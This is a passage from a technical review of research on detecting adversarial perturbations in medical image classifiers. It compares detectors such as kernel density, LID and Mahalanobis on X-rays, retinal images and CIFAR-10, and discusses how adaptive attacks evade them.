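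This part of the explanation is weaker. The heat maps cover only a few example images, and the study doesn't describe an obvious control. If an attack turns "diseased" into "healthy", there is no reason to expect the heat map for "healthy" to highlight a lesion, and the same may be true for a clean image of a healthy eye. A ResNet-50 also normally averages each feature map over all positions before its final layers, so the penultimate features contain little information about where the network responded.

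Ma and colleagues predict that an attack that works through the diseased region might produce features that no detector could tell from normal ones. That may be right, but an attacker doesn't need to stay inside the lesion to avoid detection. Yao and colleagues later hid attacks by steering the features directly, without confining the perturbation to any region.

If the claim about simple representations is correct, attacks should be easy to detect on any standardised set of pictures, including passport photographs, and harder to detect on medical images with looser framing. Dermoscopy images probably vary more than chest X-rays, and LID performed worst on them in 2019, as the claim predicts, but kernel density did not.

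Ma and colleagues plotted the features using t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close, and found that clean and attacked medical images formed almost separate groups. Yao and colleagues describe attacked X-rays in a similar plot as lying in "extreme outlier positions". The separation is informative, but t-SNE doesn't preserve large distances, so these plots can't show whether the attack moved the features a long way or only just outside a tight cluster.

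### A steady push in one direction

Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, trace the outliers to the mathematics of the attack. They consider a two-class network and an attack that tries to change the network's answer from class 0 (say, healthy) to class 1 (diseased) by lowering the cross-entropy loss for the false label, $J = -\log p_1$.

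The slope of this loss with respect to each logit $l_k$ is $p_k - y_k$, where $y_0 = 0$ and $y_1 = 1$ encode the answer that the attacker has chosen. Each logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate-layer features $z_i$, so its slope with respect to $z_i$ is just the weight $w_{ik}$. The chain rule combines the two:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,w_{ik} = p_0 w_{i0} - p_0 w_{i1} = (1 - p_1)(w_{i0} - w_{i1})$$

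The last two steps use $p_0 = 1 - p_1$, which holds because the two probabilities add up to 1. The factor $1 - p_1$ is positive and the same for every feature, and the weights are fixed after training, so the gradient's size can change during the attack but its direction can't. Since the attack lowers the loss, it pushes the features in the direction opposite to the gradient, along $w_1 - w_0$.

For example, suppose that three features have weight differences $w_{i1} - w_{i0}$ of 2, −1 and 0.1. At the start of the attack, with $p_1 = 0.02$, the push on them is (1.96, −0.98, 0.098). Once $p_1$ has reached 0.9, it is (0.2, −0.1, 0.01). The push is about ten times weaker, but its proportions are identical. (The 2020 paper has a sign wrong in its commentary, according to which the features with the larger $w_{i0} - w_{i1}$ rise. They fall, and the extended version of 2023 corrects this.)

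Other standard attacks push the features in the same direction. An untargeted attack, which raises the loss on the true label, pushes them along $p_1(w_{i1} - w_{i0})$. The CW loss is a difference between two logits, so it pushes them along $w_{i1} - w_{i0}$ at constant strength until the false class leads by $\kappa$, then stops. This shared direction is another explanation, besides reused images, for the perfect scores in the 2019 transfer test, where detectors trained on one attack recognised the others.

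The theorem is narrower than it may seem, because an attacker changes pixels and not features. Let $A$ be the matrix that records how each feature responds to each pixel, and let $d = w_1 - w_0$. A small step of size $\alpha$ by the sign of the gradient changes the features by roughly

$$\Delta z \approx \alpha A\,\mathrm{sign}(A^{\top} d)$$

The movement along $d$ is then proportional to $d^{\top}\Delta z = \alpha \lVert A^{\top} d \rVert_1$, which is never negative, so the attack does push the features steadily in that direction. But $A$ differs between images and changes from step to step, and the algebra does not limit how the features move in all the other directions. Yao and colleagues rely on plots of how the features change under BIM for those. They find that the changes resemble the weight differences, and that different attacks and different steps of one attack produce similar changes.

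Moving an image's features in a fixed direction is not enough to make them outliers. Training lowers the same loss on images of real disease, so it also favours features far along $w_1 - w_0$ for those images. An attack that pushes a healthy image's features in this direction at first moves them towards those of diseased images. They become outliers only if the attack pushes them well past those of diseased images, or if they lack the other changes that come with real disease.

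Yao and colleagues extend the result to more than two classes. If the attacker's target is class $c$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(w_{ik} - w_{ic})$$

With three or more classes, an attack can switch between raising and lowering a feature, because the probabilities of the other classes change as it proceeds. Suppose a feature's weight is 0.2 for the target class and 0.7 and −0.4 for the other two. If those two classes have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the gradient is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.34, and the attack lowers the feature. If their probabilities become 0.1 and 0.3, the gradient is −0.13, and the attack raises it.

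An attack is certain to push a feature upward at every step only if the feature's weight for the target class is at least as large as its weight for every other class. Yao and colleagues call such features "Consistent", and their CIFAR-10 measurements show that successive steps and different attacks move them in similar ways. By the same algebra, an attack can only push down a feature whose weight for the target class is the smallest.

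Every feature in a two-class network belongs to one of these groups, but only about a fifth would in a ten-class network whose weights had no particular pattern. Attacks on networks with many classes should therefore leave a less consistent trace, which might make them harder to detect. However, in the 2023 study, detectors caught standard attacks on a four-class network for brain scans at least as reliably as attacks on the two-class networks.

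The theorem applies to photographs as much as to X-rays, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't explain why attacks on medical images would be *easier* to detect. To explain that, they need evidence that the same kind of perturbation moves the features of medical images further than those of photographs.

### How far the features can move

The evidence comes from a "stress test" in the 2020 paper, which replaced BIM's usual loss with the average activation of one layer in a ResNet-50. The attack then pushed that average up or down as far as it could within a budget of 1/256, regardless of the diagnosis. The results below compare retinal photographs with CIFAR-10 for the upward push. Most of the starting values are the final value minus the reported rise.

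| Layer | Retinal images, before → after | Rise | CIFAR-10, before → after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.048 → 0.084 | 77% | 0.037 → 0.043 | 18% |
| 45 | 0.191 → 0.731 | 283% | 0.166 → 0.203 | 22% |
| 48 | 0.375 → 2.048 | 446% | 0.190 → 0.264 | 39% |

The relative rise on retinal images is about four times as large as on CIFAR-10 at layer 36 and about eleven times as large at layer 48, so the network seems to amplify the disturbance from layer to layer. The downward push had a smaller effect, cutting the average at layer 48 by 74% on retinal images and 22% on CIFAR-10. Activations in these layers can't go below zero, so the retinal average could not have fallen much further.

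Yao and colleagues combine this with the theorem to explain why attacked medical images stand out. Standard attacks push the features of any image in a consistent direction, and medical features move further under the same perturbation budget, so they end up in more extreme positions.

Image size complicates the comparison. An original CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values, while the retinal images had 196,608. Under the linear explanation of adversarial examples, many small changes add up, so an attacker could have more effect on the larger image, which has 64 times as many values to change. Yao and colleagues found some evidence for this in their brain scans, where halving each side of the image made the network noticeably more robust. Their 2023 version repeats the stress test with chest X-rays and with ImageNet, whose photographs are much closer in size to medical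 images, and the medical features again moved more. Size is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the study presents this result only as a chart.

The stress test also doesn't measure how much clean retinal images vary around 0.375, so it can't show whether a detector would find a rise to 2.048 abnormal. Ordinary attacks also don't raise every feature at once. The test shows how far features *can* move, and an attacker trying to avoid detection could use the same sensitivity to move them back into the range of clean images.

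### Intrinsic dimension and label sharpness

Two properties of the datasets might help explain why medical features are so sensitive and clean medical images so alike. One is intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the images in a dataset vary. Konz, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning*, estimated it for seven radiology datasets. They used nearly the same nearest-neighbour formula as LID, but applied it to distances between whole images and averaged the results over each dataset. The estimates include 13 for knee X-rays, 14 for X-rays of bones and joints and 20 for chest X-rays, compared with 43 for ImageNet. Resizing the images made little difference to the estimates.

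At least for pixels, a dataset with fewer dimensions leaves barely more directions in which a perturbation can depart from it. A random perturbation of an image with 150,528 values would leave either a 43-dimensional or a 13-dimensional surface almost completely, with about 0.03% of its squared length inside the first and about 0.01% inside the second.

A better argument is that clean images crowd together faster as a dataset grows if its intrinsic dimension is low, so a detector such as kernel density should be able to pick up smaller displacements. In a dataset with intrinsic dimension $d$, the typical distance from an image to its nearest neighbour among $N$ others shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$. Collecting a hundred times as many images shortens this distance by about 30% when $d = 13$, but by only 10% when $d = 43$. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset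 Properties on Generalization*, found that the intrinsic dimension of the features in a network's last hidden layer is usually no higher than that of the dataset, so the argument may apply to features too.

However, the 2024 paper also shows that intrinsic dimension can explain little, because it varies widely among both medical and natural datasets. Chest X-rays and CIFAR-10 both have an intrinsic dimension of about 15 to 17, so a lower intrinsic dimension can't be why attacks on chest X-rays are easier to detect than attacks on CIFAR-10.

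In 2022, Konz and colleagues trained networks on two-class tasks with 500 to 2,000 images and found that knee, bone and chest X-rays were all harder to learn from than ImageNet, despite having less than half as many dimensions. Images that vary in few ways can therefore still be hard to diagnose, which also casts doubt on part of Ma and colleagues' account, where they argue that medical networks are fragile mainly because a ResNet-50 is needlessly large for a simple diagnostic task.

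Konz and Mazurowski propose a second property, label sharpness, which measures how similar two images can be and still have different labels. They take 1,000 images, half from each class, and compute

$$\hat K = \max_{j,k} \frac{|y_j - y_k|}{\lVert x_j - x_k \rVert}$$

where $x$ is an image and $y$ its label, 0 or 1. Pairs with the same label contribute nothing, so $\hat K$ is one divided by the distance between the two most similar images with different labels. It is typically about $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ for radiology datasets and $1 \times 10^{-4}$ for natural ones, which means that the closest such pair is about 4,000 units apart in radiology and 10,000 in natural images. The difference makes sense. A small tumour changes the label of a breast scan and leaves the rest of the picture alone, while photographs from different classes usually look quite different.

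A network that has to separate nearly identical images must respond strongly to small differences, and an attacker could exploit that response. Konz and Mazurowski support this with a theorem that, for a large enough training set, the guaranteed minimum size of a perturbation that produces a wrong answer shrinks in proportion to $1/\hat K$. But their proof applies a result about how smoothly the network behaves on real images to adversarial images, which their assumptions exclude.

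Distances of 4,000 and 10,000 also conflict with the paper's description of pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, because two colour images of this size could then be at most 388 apart. Distances that large are only possible if the values run from 0 to 255. On that scale, a perturbation that changes every value by one level has a length of 388. It would change the output of a network exactly as sharp as the radiology labels by at most $388 \times 2.5 \times 10^{-4}$, or about 0.1, which wouldn't flip a confident diagnosis. Real networks' diagnoses do flip, so the networks must be much sharper than their labels require, and label sharpness can be only part of the reason.

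Konz and Mazurowski trained six networks on each of eleven datasets, attacked them with FGSM at four budgets, and compared the damage with label sharpness. Across all eleven datasets, the correlation was positive for every network and budget, ranging from 0.18 to 0.77. Among the four natural-image datasets alone, it was always negative, from −0.24 to −0.66, and among the medical datasets it ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Much of the overall correlation therefore comes from the difference between medical and natural images, and any other property that separates the two would also correlate with the damage.

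They also measured a set of skin-lesion images, whose label sharpness of about $10^{-4}$ is lower than that of every radiology dataset. With some architectures, networks trained on these images were less robust than those trained on photographs but more robust than those trained on radiology images. With others, they were about as robust as the networks trained on photographs. Yet kernel density detected attacks on dermoscopy images perfectly in 2019, so detection doesn't seem to need high label sharpness.

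A side experiment by Konz and Mazurowski, who didn't study detection, suggests a good way to test whether sharpness makes attacks easier to detect. They labelled the same collection of brain CT scans in two ways. The sharpness was $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$ when the task was to identify any haemorrhage and $1.45 \times 10^{-4}$ when it was to identify epidural haemorrhage alone. If sharpness does help, detectors should do better on the first task. The type of scan, layout and image size would be the same for both tasks, unlike in any comparison between X-rays and photographs.

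### Overshooting the decision boundary

Attacks on medical images might also be easy to detect because researchers make them stronger than necessary. Studies usually give every attack a fixed perturbation budget, and the standard iterative attacks tend to use all of it. If a fragile network's prediction changes after a fraction of the budget, the remaining perturbation can push the features far past the decision boundary.

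An invented example with a single feature shows the effect. Suppose the feature averages −2 in clean healthy images and +2 in clean diseased images, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, and the network diagnoses disease whenever the value is above 0. An attack that moves a healthy image to +0.1 changes the diagnosis but leaves the image 3.8 standard deviations below the diseased average, where few real cases lie. An attack that stops at +2 matches the diseased average, so no test of this feature alone could detect it. An attack that continues to +8 ends up 12 standard deviations above that average, and any sensible detector would catch it.

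Detection should depend on how much the perturbation budget exceeds what the attack needs, but it doesn't get steadily easier as that excess grows. A barely successful attack is suspicious, a moderately strong one is hidden and a very strong one is obvious, even though the diagnosis is equally wrong in all three cases.

Attacks on medical networks need only a very small perturbation budget. Ma and colleagues found that PGD cut accuracy on two-class chest X-rays from 93.99% to 0.56% with a budget of 0.3/255, so a budget of 1/255 is more than three times what the attack needed. They also measured how the loss changed as they shifted individual images by up to 8/255 along two directions, one from the network's own gradient and one from surrogate models. The loss rose very steeply around medical images and stayed fairly flat around natural ones.

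The gradient formulas show why an attack doesn't slow down once it has succeeded. In the untargeted attacks that Ma and colleagues used, the gradient with respect to the features is proportional to $p_1$, the probability of the wrong diagnosis, so it is largest after the diagnosis has flipped. In a targeted attack, the gradient shrinks with $1 - p_1$, but BIM and PGD use only its sign, so they move each pixel by a full step even if the gradient is a millionth of its original size.

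Yao and colleagues provide indirect evidence that overshoot affects detection. Their attacks needed a budget of about 0.5/256 on chest X-rays and 8/256 on CIFAR-10 to succeed at least 95% of the time. When they doubled the CIFAR-10 budget to 16/256, the AUC of the kernel density detector rose from 76.4% to 87.5% and that of the Mahalanobis detector from 91.4% to 99.0%. Joel and colleagues also found larger perturbations easier to detect in all three types of scan they studied.

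The doubled budget also allows a rough comparison at equal strength, since 16/256 on CIFAR-10 and 1/256 on chest X-rays are each about twice the size needed for the attack. All five detectors scored 100% on the X-rays. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector came close to 100%, but kernel density and LID were about 10 points or more behind. So overshoot could explain part of the difference between the two datasets, but probably not all of it.

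It might also explain why the four-class brain scans didn't fit the prediction about the number of classes. BIM fooled the brain network more often than it fooled the networks for two-dimensional images, and the gap was clearest at a perturbation limit of about 0.02/256. The detection tests used a limit of 1/256, which is about fifty times as large.

The CW attack provides the best evidence that overshoot isn't the whole explanation. Yao and colleagues set its confidence parameter $\kappa$ to the average gap between the two highest logits in each dataset. The attack therefore stops once the network is about as confident in the wrong diagnosis as it typically is in its answers, or near +2 in the example. Detectors still caught nearly all of these attacks on all three medical datasets.

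Matching the logit gap controls the features only along $w_1 - w_0$. The attack can still leave abnormal values in earlier layers and in the many directions that don't affect the diagnosis, and several of the detectors use those values too. This fits the idea that clean medical images are tightly clustered, so even a shift perpendicular to $w_1 - w_0$ stands out.

None of these studies tests overshoot directly. A direct test would be to attack medical and natural images of the same size, stop each attack at the logit gap of a typical clean image, and compare how often the detectors catch the attacks on each kind of image.

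## Whether medical images are really easier than natural ones

Ma and colleagues concluded in 2019 that attacks on medical images are "much easier to detect" than attacks on natural ones, but they ran their detectors only on medical images. Their AUCs for natural images, often below 80%, came from two earlier papers that used different networks and versions of the attacks, so image type is only one possible reason for the gap.

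Not everyone takes the claim for granted. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska write that standard methods have had limited success on medical images because the images are high-dimensional and specialised. However, their examples are adversarial training and input preprocessing, not feature-based detectors.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

In one of the two earlier papers, the 2018 study that introduced the LID detector, Ma and colleagues tested two versions of BIM on CIFAR-10. One stops as soon as the network makes a mistake, and the other always takes 50 steps. The 2019 medical study used only the second kind, with 40 steps. The table compares the AUCs, in percent, from the two studies. The medical columns give the lowest and highest scores across retinal photographs, chest X-rays and dermoscopy.

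| Attack | Kernel density, CIFAR-10 | Kernel density, medical | LID, CIFAR-10 | LID, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 64.92 | 99.29–100 | 82.38 | 64.83–94.20 |
| BIM, stopped at first mistake | 68.38 | not tested | 82.51 | not tested |
| BIM, fixed number of steps | 98.70 | 100 | 99.78 | 95.37–99.63 |
| CW | 91.35 | 100 | 98.94 | 95.90–99.20 |

Kernel density does perform worse on CIFAR-10 against the one-step attack. But its low score against BIM comes from a version of the attack that the medical study didn't test. Against the version that both studies tested, it reached 98.70% on CIFAR-10, so detection on medical images could be only slightly better.

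LID's scores contradict the claim. LID did better on CIFAR-10 than on chest X-rays or moles against all three attacks that both studies used, but it did even better on retinal photographs against two of the three.

This comparison isn't fair either. The 2018 network had 12 layers and classified only 84.56% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the CW attacks limited the perturbation in different ways. The 2018 detectors also faced a harder test, because a third of the test images had added random noise that the detectors were supposed to accept as harmless. The description of the medical experiment mentions no such images.

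A detector's AUC can differ greatly between studies depending on whether they test it on noisy but harmless images. A detector that reacts to any disturbance might rank every attacked image above every clean one but be unable to tell attacked images from noisy ones. Its AUC would be 100% if all the harmless images were clean, but 75% if half of them were noisy, which is the average of 100% for the clean images and 50% for the noisy ones.

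Kernel density also depends heavily on its bandwidth, which sets how near a training image must be to count as a neighbour. The best bandwidth in the 2018 paper was 3.79 for MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and 0.26 for CIFAR-10. A researcher who tuned the bandwidth on one dataset and reused it on another could easily mistake the effect of bad tuning for a difference between the images.

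### The closest comparison

Yao and colleagues came closer to a matched test in their 2023 study. They attacked ResNet-50 networks on both CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays with the same attack, BIM, and tried the same five detectors on each. The AUCs, in percent, were:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, budget 8/256 | CIFAR-10, budget 16/256 | Chest X-rays, budget 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 76.4 | 87.5 | 100 |
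| LID | 80.8 | 90.3 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis | 91.4 | 99.0 | 100 |
| SVM on features | 96.9 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Neural network on features | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |

At the smaller CIFAR-10 budget, the X-rays have an advantage of 23.6 points for kernel density and 19.2 for LID, but only 3.1 for the SVM and 0.2 for the neural network. The SVM and kernel density both use the penultimate-layer features. Attacks on photographs must therefore change those features in a way the SVM can detect, but the change is not mainly an increase in distance from the clean images. On X-rays it is, so even a crude measure of distance is enough. The defensible claim is that *simple* detectors work better on medical images, since a defender who trains a detector on attacked examples gains almost nothing from the images being medical.

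The X-ray scores are at their maximum, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The test set contained only about 320 clean X-rays, so a detector that caught every attack on them could still miss about 1% of attacks in general. But the result doesn't seem to be specific to one perturbation budget or network. Yao and colleagues also plot detection at several budgets, on X-rays and retinal photographs, with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and most of the AUCs stay around 100%.

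Bayesian uncertainty, the detector that measures how much the output varies under dropout, is an exception. Yao and colleagues (2020) report that its AUCs under BIM and PGD were 58.9% and 61.9% on retinal photographs, and 49.9% and 49.2% on chest X-rays, where it did no better than guessing. Under CW, its AUCs were 93.0% on the retinal photographs and 98.3% on the X-rays.

The 2018 LID paper suggests why. An attack that runs for a fixed number of steps can push an image so far past the decision boundary that dropout no longer changes the answer. On CIFAR-10, when Ma and colleagues trained the uncertainty detector on one-step attacks and tested it on fixed-step BIM, its AUC was 2.65%. Almost all the attacked images had lower uncertainty than the harmless ones, so the detector ranked them backwards. When they trained it on BIM itself, it could learn to treat low uncertainty as a sign of attack,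 and its AUC was 97.32%, far above the medical scores for the same kind of attack.

Medical images also lose much of their advantage when the attacker works through a surrogate model. In one 2023 experiment, Yao and colleagues ran standard BIM attacks with a budget of 4/256 on networks they had trained as substitutes for the target. On chest X-rays with a VGG-16 network, 98.3% of the attacks succeeded. Kernel density detected them with an AUC of 46.4%, the SVM with 73.6% and LID with 81.3%. Kernel density and the SVM did worse here than on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had direct access to the network. The neural-network detector still reached 98.5%.

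So the model an attack's gradients come from can affect detection more than the type of image does. This experiment was not repeated on CIFAR-10, and transferred attacks on photographs may be just as hard to detect.

### Image size, classes and pretraining

Each X-ray in the 2023 comparison had 64 times as many colour values as an original CIFAR-10 picture. If the CIFAR-10 network took its pictures at their original size, the two budgets in the main comparison turn out to be equal by one measure and very unequal by another. The straight-line ($L_2$) length of a perturbation that changes $n$ values by $k$ levels each is $k\sqrt{n}$:

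$$8 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 443 \qquad\qquad 1 \times \sqrt{196{,}608} \approx 443$$

But the total change is $kn$, which is 24,576 levels for the CIFAR-10 picture and 196,608 for the X-ray. If the effects of small changes add up, as in the linear explanation of adversarial examples, the attack on the X-ray has eight times as much change to add up. Some of the apparent medical effect could therefore come from using larger pictures.

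Two papers on natural images report that other kinds of detector work less well on small images. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) reports slightly lower detection rates on CIFAR-10 and attributes the difference to its lower dimension, which leaves images further from the decision boundary than in ImageNet. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) models the differences between neighbouring pixels and reports that its detector performs poorly on CIFAR-10 and MNIST because the images are too small. Neither detector resembles kernel density or LID, so these results make the size explanation plausible but don't confirm it.

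CIFAR-10 also has ten classes while the X-ray task has two, which should make attacks on the X-rays more alike and easier to learn. Yao and colleagues aimed each attack at a chosen class, which is harder on CIFAR-10, where there are nine wrong classes, than on the X-rays, where there is only one.

The perfect detection scores on their four-class brain scans are some evidence against this explanation, but four classes are far fewer than ten. Ma and colleagues could have tested the effect in 2019, because they had trained and attacked chest X-ray networks with two, three and four classes, but they ran the detectors only on the two-class version.

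Pretraining might matter because a network pretrained on ImageNet's thousand kinds of object has many features that an X-ray rarely activates. An attack could activate them, and a detector would then find values that no clean X-ray produces. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 should have fewer features that its own images rarely activate. The medical ResNet-50s in both groups' work started from ImageNet weights, while the descriptions of the CIFAR-10 networks don't mention pretraining.

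The brain scans are also evidence against this idea. Because the scans are three-dimensional, Yao and colleagues replaced the two-dimensional filters of a ResNet-18 with three-dimensional ones, which can't use ImageNet weights without conversion. The network was therefore probably trained from scratch, and if so, detection can be perfect without pretraining.

### Budget and attack confidence

The fairer comparison in the 2023 results is between X-rays at 1/256 and CIFAR-10 at 16/256, because each perturbation budget is about twice what the attack needs on those images. The X-ray advantage then shrinks to 12.5 points for kernel density, 9.7 for LID and at most 1 for the other three detectors.

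Attack confidence, which the parameter $\kappa$ controls in CW, is a separate setting. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, varied it while keeping everything else fixed. They used the networks from the 2018 LID paper and attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each of two datasets with the $L_2$ version of CW. They trained a new LID detector for each value of $\kappa$, so each detector was trained on the same attack and confidence it had to detect.

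| $\kappa$ | CIFAR-10, AUC | CIFAR-10, attacks caught | MNIST, AUC | MNIST, attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.05% | 89.17% | 89.19% | 58.56% |
| 10 | 93.87% | 65.35% | 85.99% | 53.83% |
| 20 | 83.24% | 43.18% | 78.61% | 36.79% |
| 30 | 82.87% | 43.31% | 77.75% | 31.45% |
| 40 | 82.87% | 40.38% | 81.94% | 48.89% |

On CIFAR-10, the AUC fell by 16 points and the share of attacks caught fell by more than half. The AUC drop within this one dataset is nearly as large as the 19.2-point gap for LID between CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays.

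More varied training data didn't help. When Lu, Chen and Yu trained a detector on all five confidence levels, its AUC against zero-confidence CW attacks on CIFAR-10 was 84.18%, compared with 99.05% for a detector trained only on those attacks. They also tested EAD, a relative of CW that also limits the sum of the pixel changes. At zero confidence, one version of EAD reduced LID's AUC on CIFAR-10 to 82.22%, even though the detector was trained on the same attack.

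Raising $\kappa$ makes CW harder to detect, even though a larger budget makes BIM easier to detect. This is probably because the $L_2$ version of CW also keeps the perturbation small, so a higher $\kappa$ moves the image deeper into the wrong class, where clean images of that class also lie, without the unnecessary disturbance that BIM adds.

This confound could make the medical advantage look larger or smaller than it is. According to Lu, Chen and Yu, the CIFAR-10 results in the 2018 paper came from attacks with $\kappa = 0$, the setting that suits LID best. When Yao and colleagues matched $\kappa$ to each medical dataset's average logit gap, LID still scored 98.8% on retinal photographs and 99.2% on X-rays. If the same rule gave a $\kappa$ of 10 or 20 on CIFAR-10, LID would probably do worse there, and the medical advantage would be larger than the published CW figures suggest. The 2019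 medical study gives step sizes for its CW attack but no value for $\kappa$, so nobody can adjust its results in this way.

### Digits and photographs

If adversarial perturbations are easier to detect on medical images because those images are standardised, they should also be easier to detect on other standardised images. MNIST is a good test, since every image shows a pale digit centred on a black square. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested several detectors on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, using CW attacks that were not adapted to the detector.

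| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained to recognise attacked images | 98–98.5% caught | 70% caught, with 40% false alarms |
| Principal components of the pixels | detects attacks | no detectable difference |
| Kernel density | detects attacks | fails |
| Principal components of hidden layers | 62% caught, with 37% false alarms | 56% caught, with 40% false alarms |
| Dropout uncertainty | 75% caught | 95% caught |

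Detection was mostly easier on MNIST digits than on CIFAR-10, and the difference was very large for kernel density. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than the images they came from, so a detector that looks for low density could not work. Image size can't explain the difference, because MNIST images have only 784 values, about a quarter as many as CIFAR-10 images.

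However, dropout uncertainty did better on CIFAR-10, and so did LID in the zero-confidence tests by Lu, Chen and Yu. The LID result is puzzling because the 2018 LID paper reports 99.24% on MNIST, while Lu, Chen and Yu found 89.19% against what should be nearly the same attack on the same network. A ten-point gap between datasets in different papers is weak evidence that detection is easier on one of them, since two groups can differ by that much on the same dataset.

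Carlini and Wagner also explained why one of the detectors succeeded on MNIST. Principal component analysis describes each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much of the dataset's variation they account for. The last 74 of MNIST's 784 patterns account for almost none, because they are concentrated in the border pixels, which are nearly always black. Typical attacks brighten those pixels slightly, which the detector picks up. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged, so the signal is a quirk of the dataset rather than a property of adversarial examples.

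Medical images may contain similar quirks. A retinal photograph usually has black corners around the round field of view, and many X-rays have dark margins. Standard attacks can change those pixels, and the change might show up in the network's features. An easy test would be to restrict the perturbation to the retina or the body and see whether detection gets worse, but none of the medical studies described here does this.

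### The experiment that would settle it

Konz and Mazurowski set up most of what a matched comparison needs, but they studied vulnerability, not detection. They turned every task into a choice between two equally common classes, picking random pairs of classes from the natural datasets and averaging over five pairs. They resized all the images to 224 by 224 pixels and trained the same six networks on between 500 and 1,750 images from each dataset. Medical models were still more vulnerable overall, so differences in image size, number of classes and architecture can't explain all of the gap in vulnerability. It is unknown whether the same is true of detection.

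ImageNet would be the best natural dataset for the comparison. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 picture gives the attacker more pixels to change but adds no detail. The networks should start from random weights, because a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned from photographs like those in the test. A second run could start from weights pretrained on images unrelated to both the medical and natural datasets, such as satellite images.

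For each network, the researchers would find the smallest budget at which 95% of attacks succeed, then test the detectors at one, two and four times that budget. They would add a CW attack with $\kappa$ set to the network's average logit gap, and attacks transferred from a surrogate. They would need to tune each detector separately for each dataset, include noisy images among the harmless ones, and use equal numbers of clean and attacked images within each predicted class. Since several detectors already score 100%, the most useful result would be the share of attacks caught at a false alarm rate of 1% or lower.

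The experiment should also include passport photographs and loosely framed medical images, such as pictures of skin taken with patients' phones, to separate the effect of standardisation from that of the medical task. If perturbations were still easier to detect on X-rays than on passport photographs at every multiple of the minimum budget, something about the medical task would have to explain the difference, perhaps the fine distinctions that a diagnosis requires.

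## The case that an attacker who plans for detection can avoid it

Nearly all the detection scores so far come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. An attacker who expects a detector can look for a perturbation that changes the diagnosis and keeps the detector's score low. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner did this to ten detectors, using photographs and handwritten digits. Yao and colleagues later hid attacks on medical images from six detectors, most of which had caught almost every standard attack.

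The medical result is a serious problem for the claim that these attacks are easy to detect. But it is less complete than it first appears, because some of the detectors failed in a way that would be easy to fix, at least until the attacker adapted.

### Ten detectors, all evaded

The ten detectors came from seven papers. Some used a second neural network to recognise attacks, some looked for unusual statistics in the pixels or features, and two checked whether blurring the image or randomly altering the network changed the network's answer.

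Carlini and Wagner expected evasion to work because a detector's score depends on the pixels, just as the classifier's output does. An attacker who knows both models can combine them into one model with an extra class, "adversarial", and run an ordinary targeted attack on it. If the combined model outputs the class the attacker wants, it hasn't output "adversarial", so the image has also passed detection.

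They judged each detector by how much larger the perturbation had to be to evade it. The table gives the average straight-line ($L_2$) length of the perturbations in five of the tests.

| Detector | Dataset | Perturbation with no detector | Perturbation that evades the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
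| Network that examines hidden layers (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

Evading the hidden-layer detector raised the typical change in a CIFAR-10 colour value from about 0.8 to 1.0 brightness levels, assuming that pixel values span a range of 1. Nobody would notice a change that small. Kernel density was harder to evade on MNIST, where the typical change rose from about 19 levels to 35. Carlini and Wagner say that people could begin to notice perturbations of that size. On CIFAR-10, kernel density had already failed against a standard attack.

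Carlini and Wagner say dropout uncertainty was the only one of the ten defences that they didn't completely break. The first adaptive attack on it failed because the attack's loss was hard to optimise, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. They then searched for perturbations that fooled many randomly thinned copies of the network at once, and 98% of those attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but people still couldn't see it.

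Dropout uncertainty would have looked fairly secure if testing had stopped after the first attempt, which is a reason to be cautious about the noise-based detector from Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska. They concede that the Mahalanobis detector is vulnerable to adaptive attacks, but say their own method has an "inability to craft an adaptive attack" because it is difficult to make an attack that survives random noise. They do not report trying to make one. In the 2017 tests, blurring an image undid 80% of the attacks that had only just succeeded, but an attack that took the blur into account did not need a larger perturbation. Noise is harder to plan for than a fixed blur, but the dropout result suggests that an attacker could do it.

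Carlini and Wagner conclude that there are "no known intrinsic properties" that distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary images. This reflects what researchers knew in 2017, and the failure of ten detectors can't prove that an eleventh will fail. But those failures do show that a detector needs to look for a mark that any attack must leave in order to work, even if the attacker is trying to avoid detection. The brightened border pixels on MNIST weren't such a mark, since an attacker could leave the border alone. The abnormal features of attacked medical images may not be one either, because the theorem about gradient direction only describes how standard attacks push the features.

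There was still some reason to hope that medical images would be different. Evading kernel density detection required a larger perturbation on MNIST, whose images are highly standardised, and medical images are standardised too. An attacker might therefore need a visible perturbation to make an X-ray's features look normal.

### Hiding an attack among clean medical images

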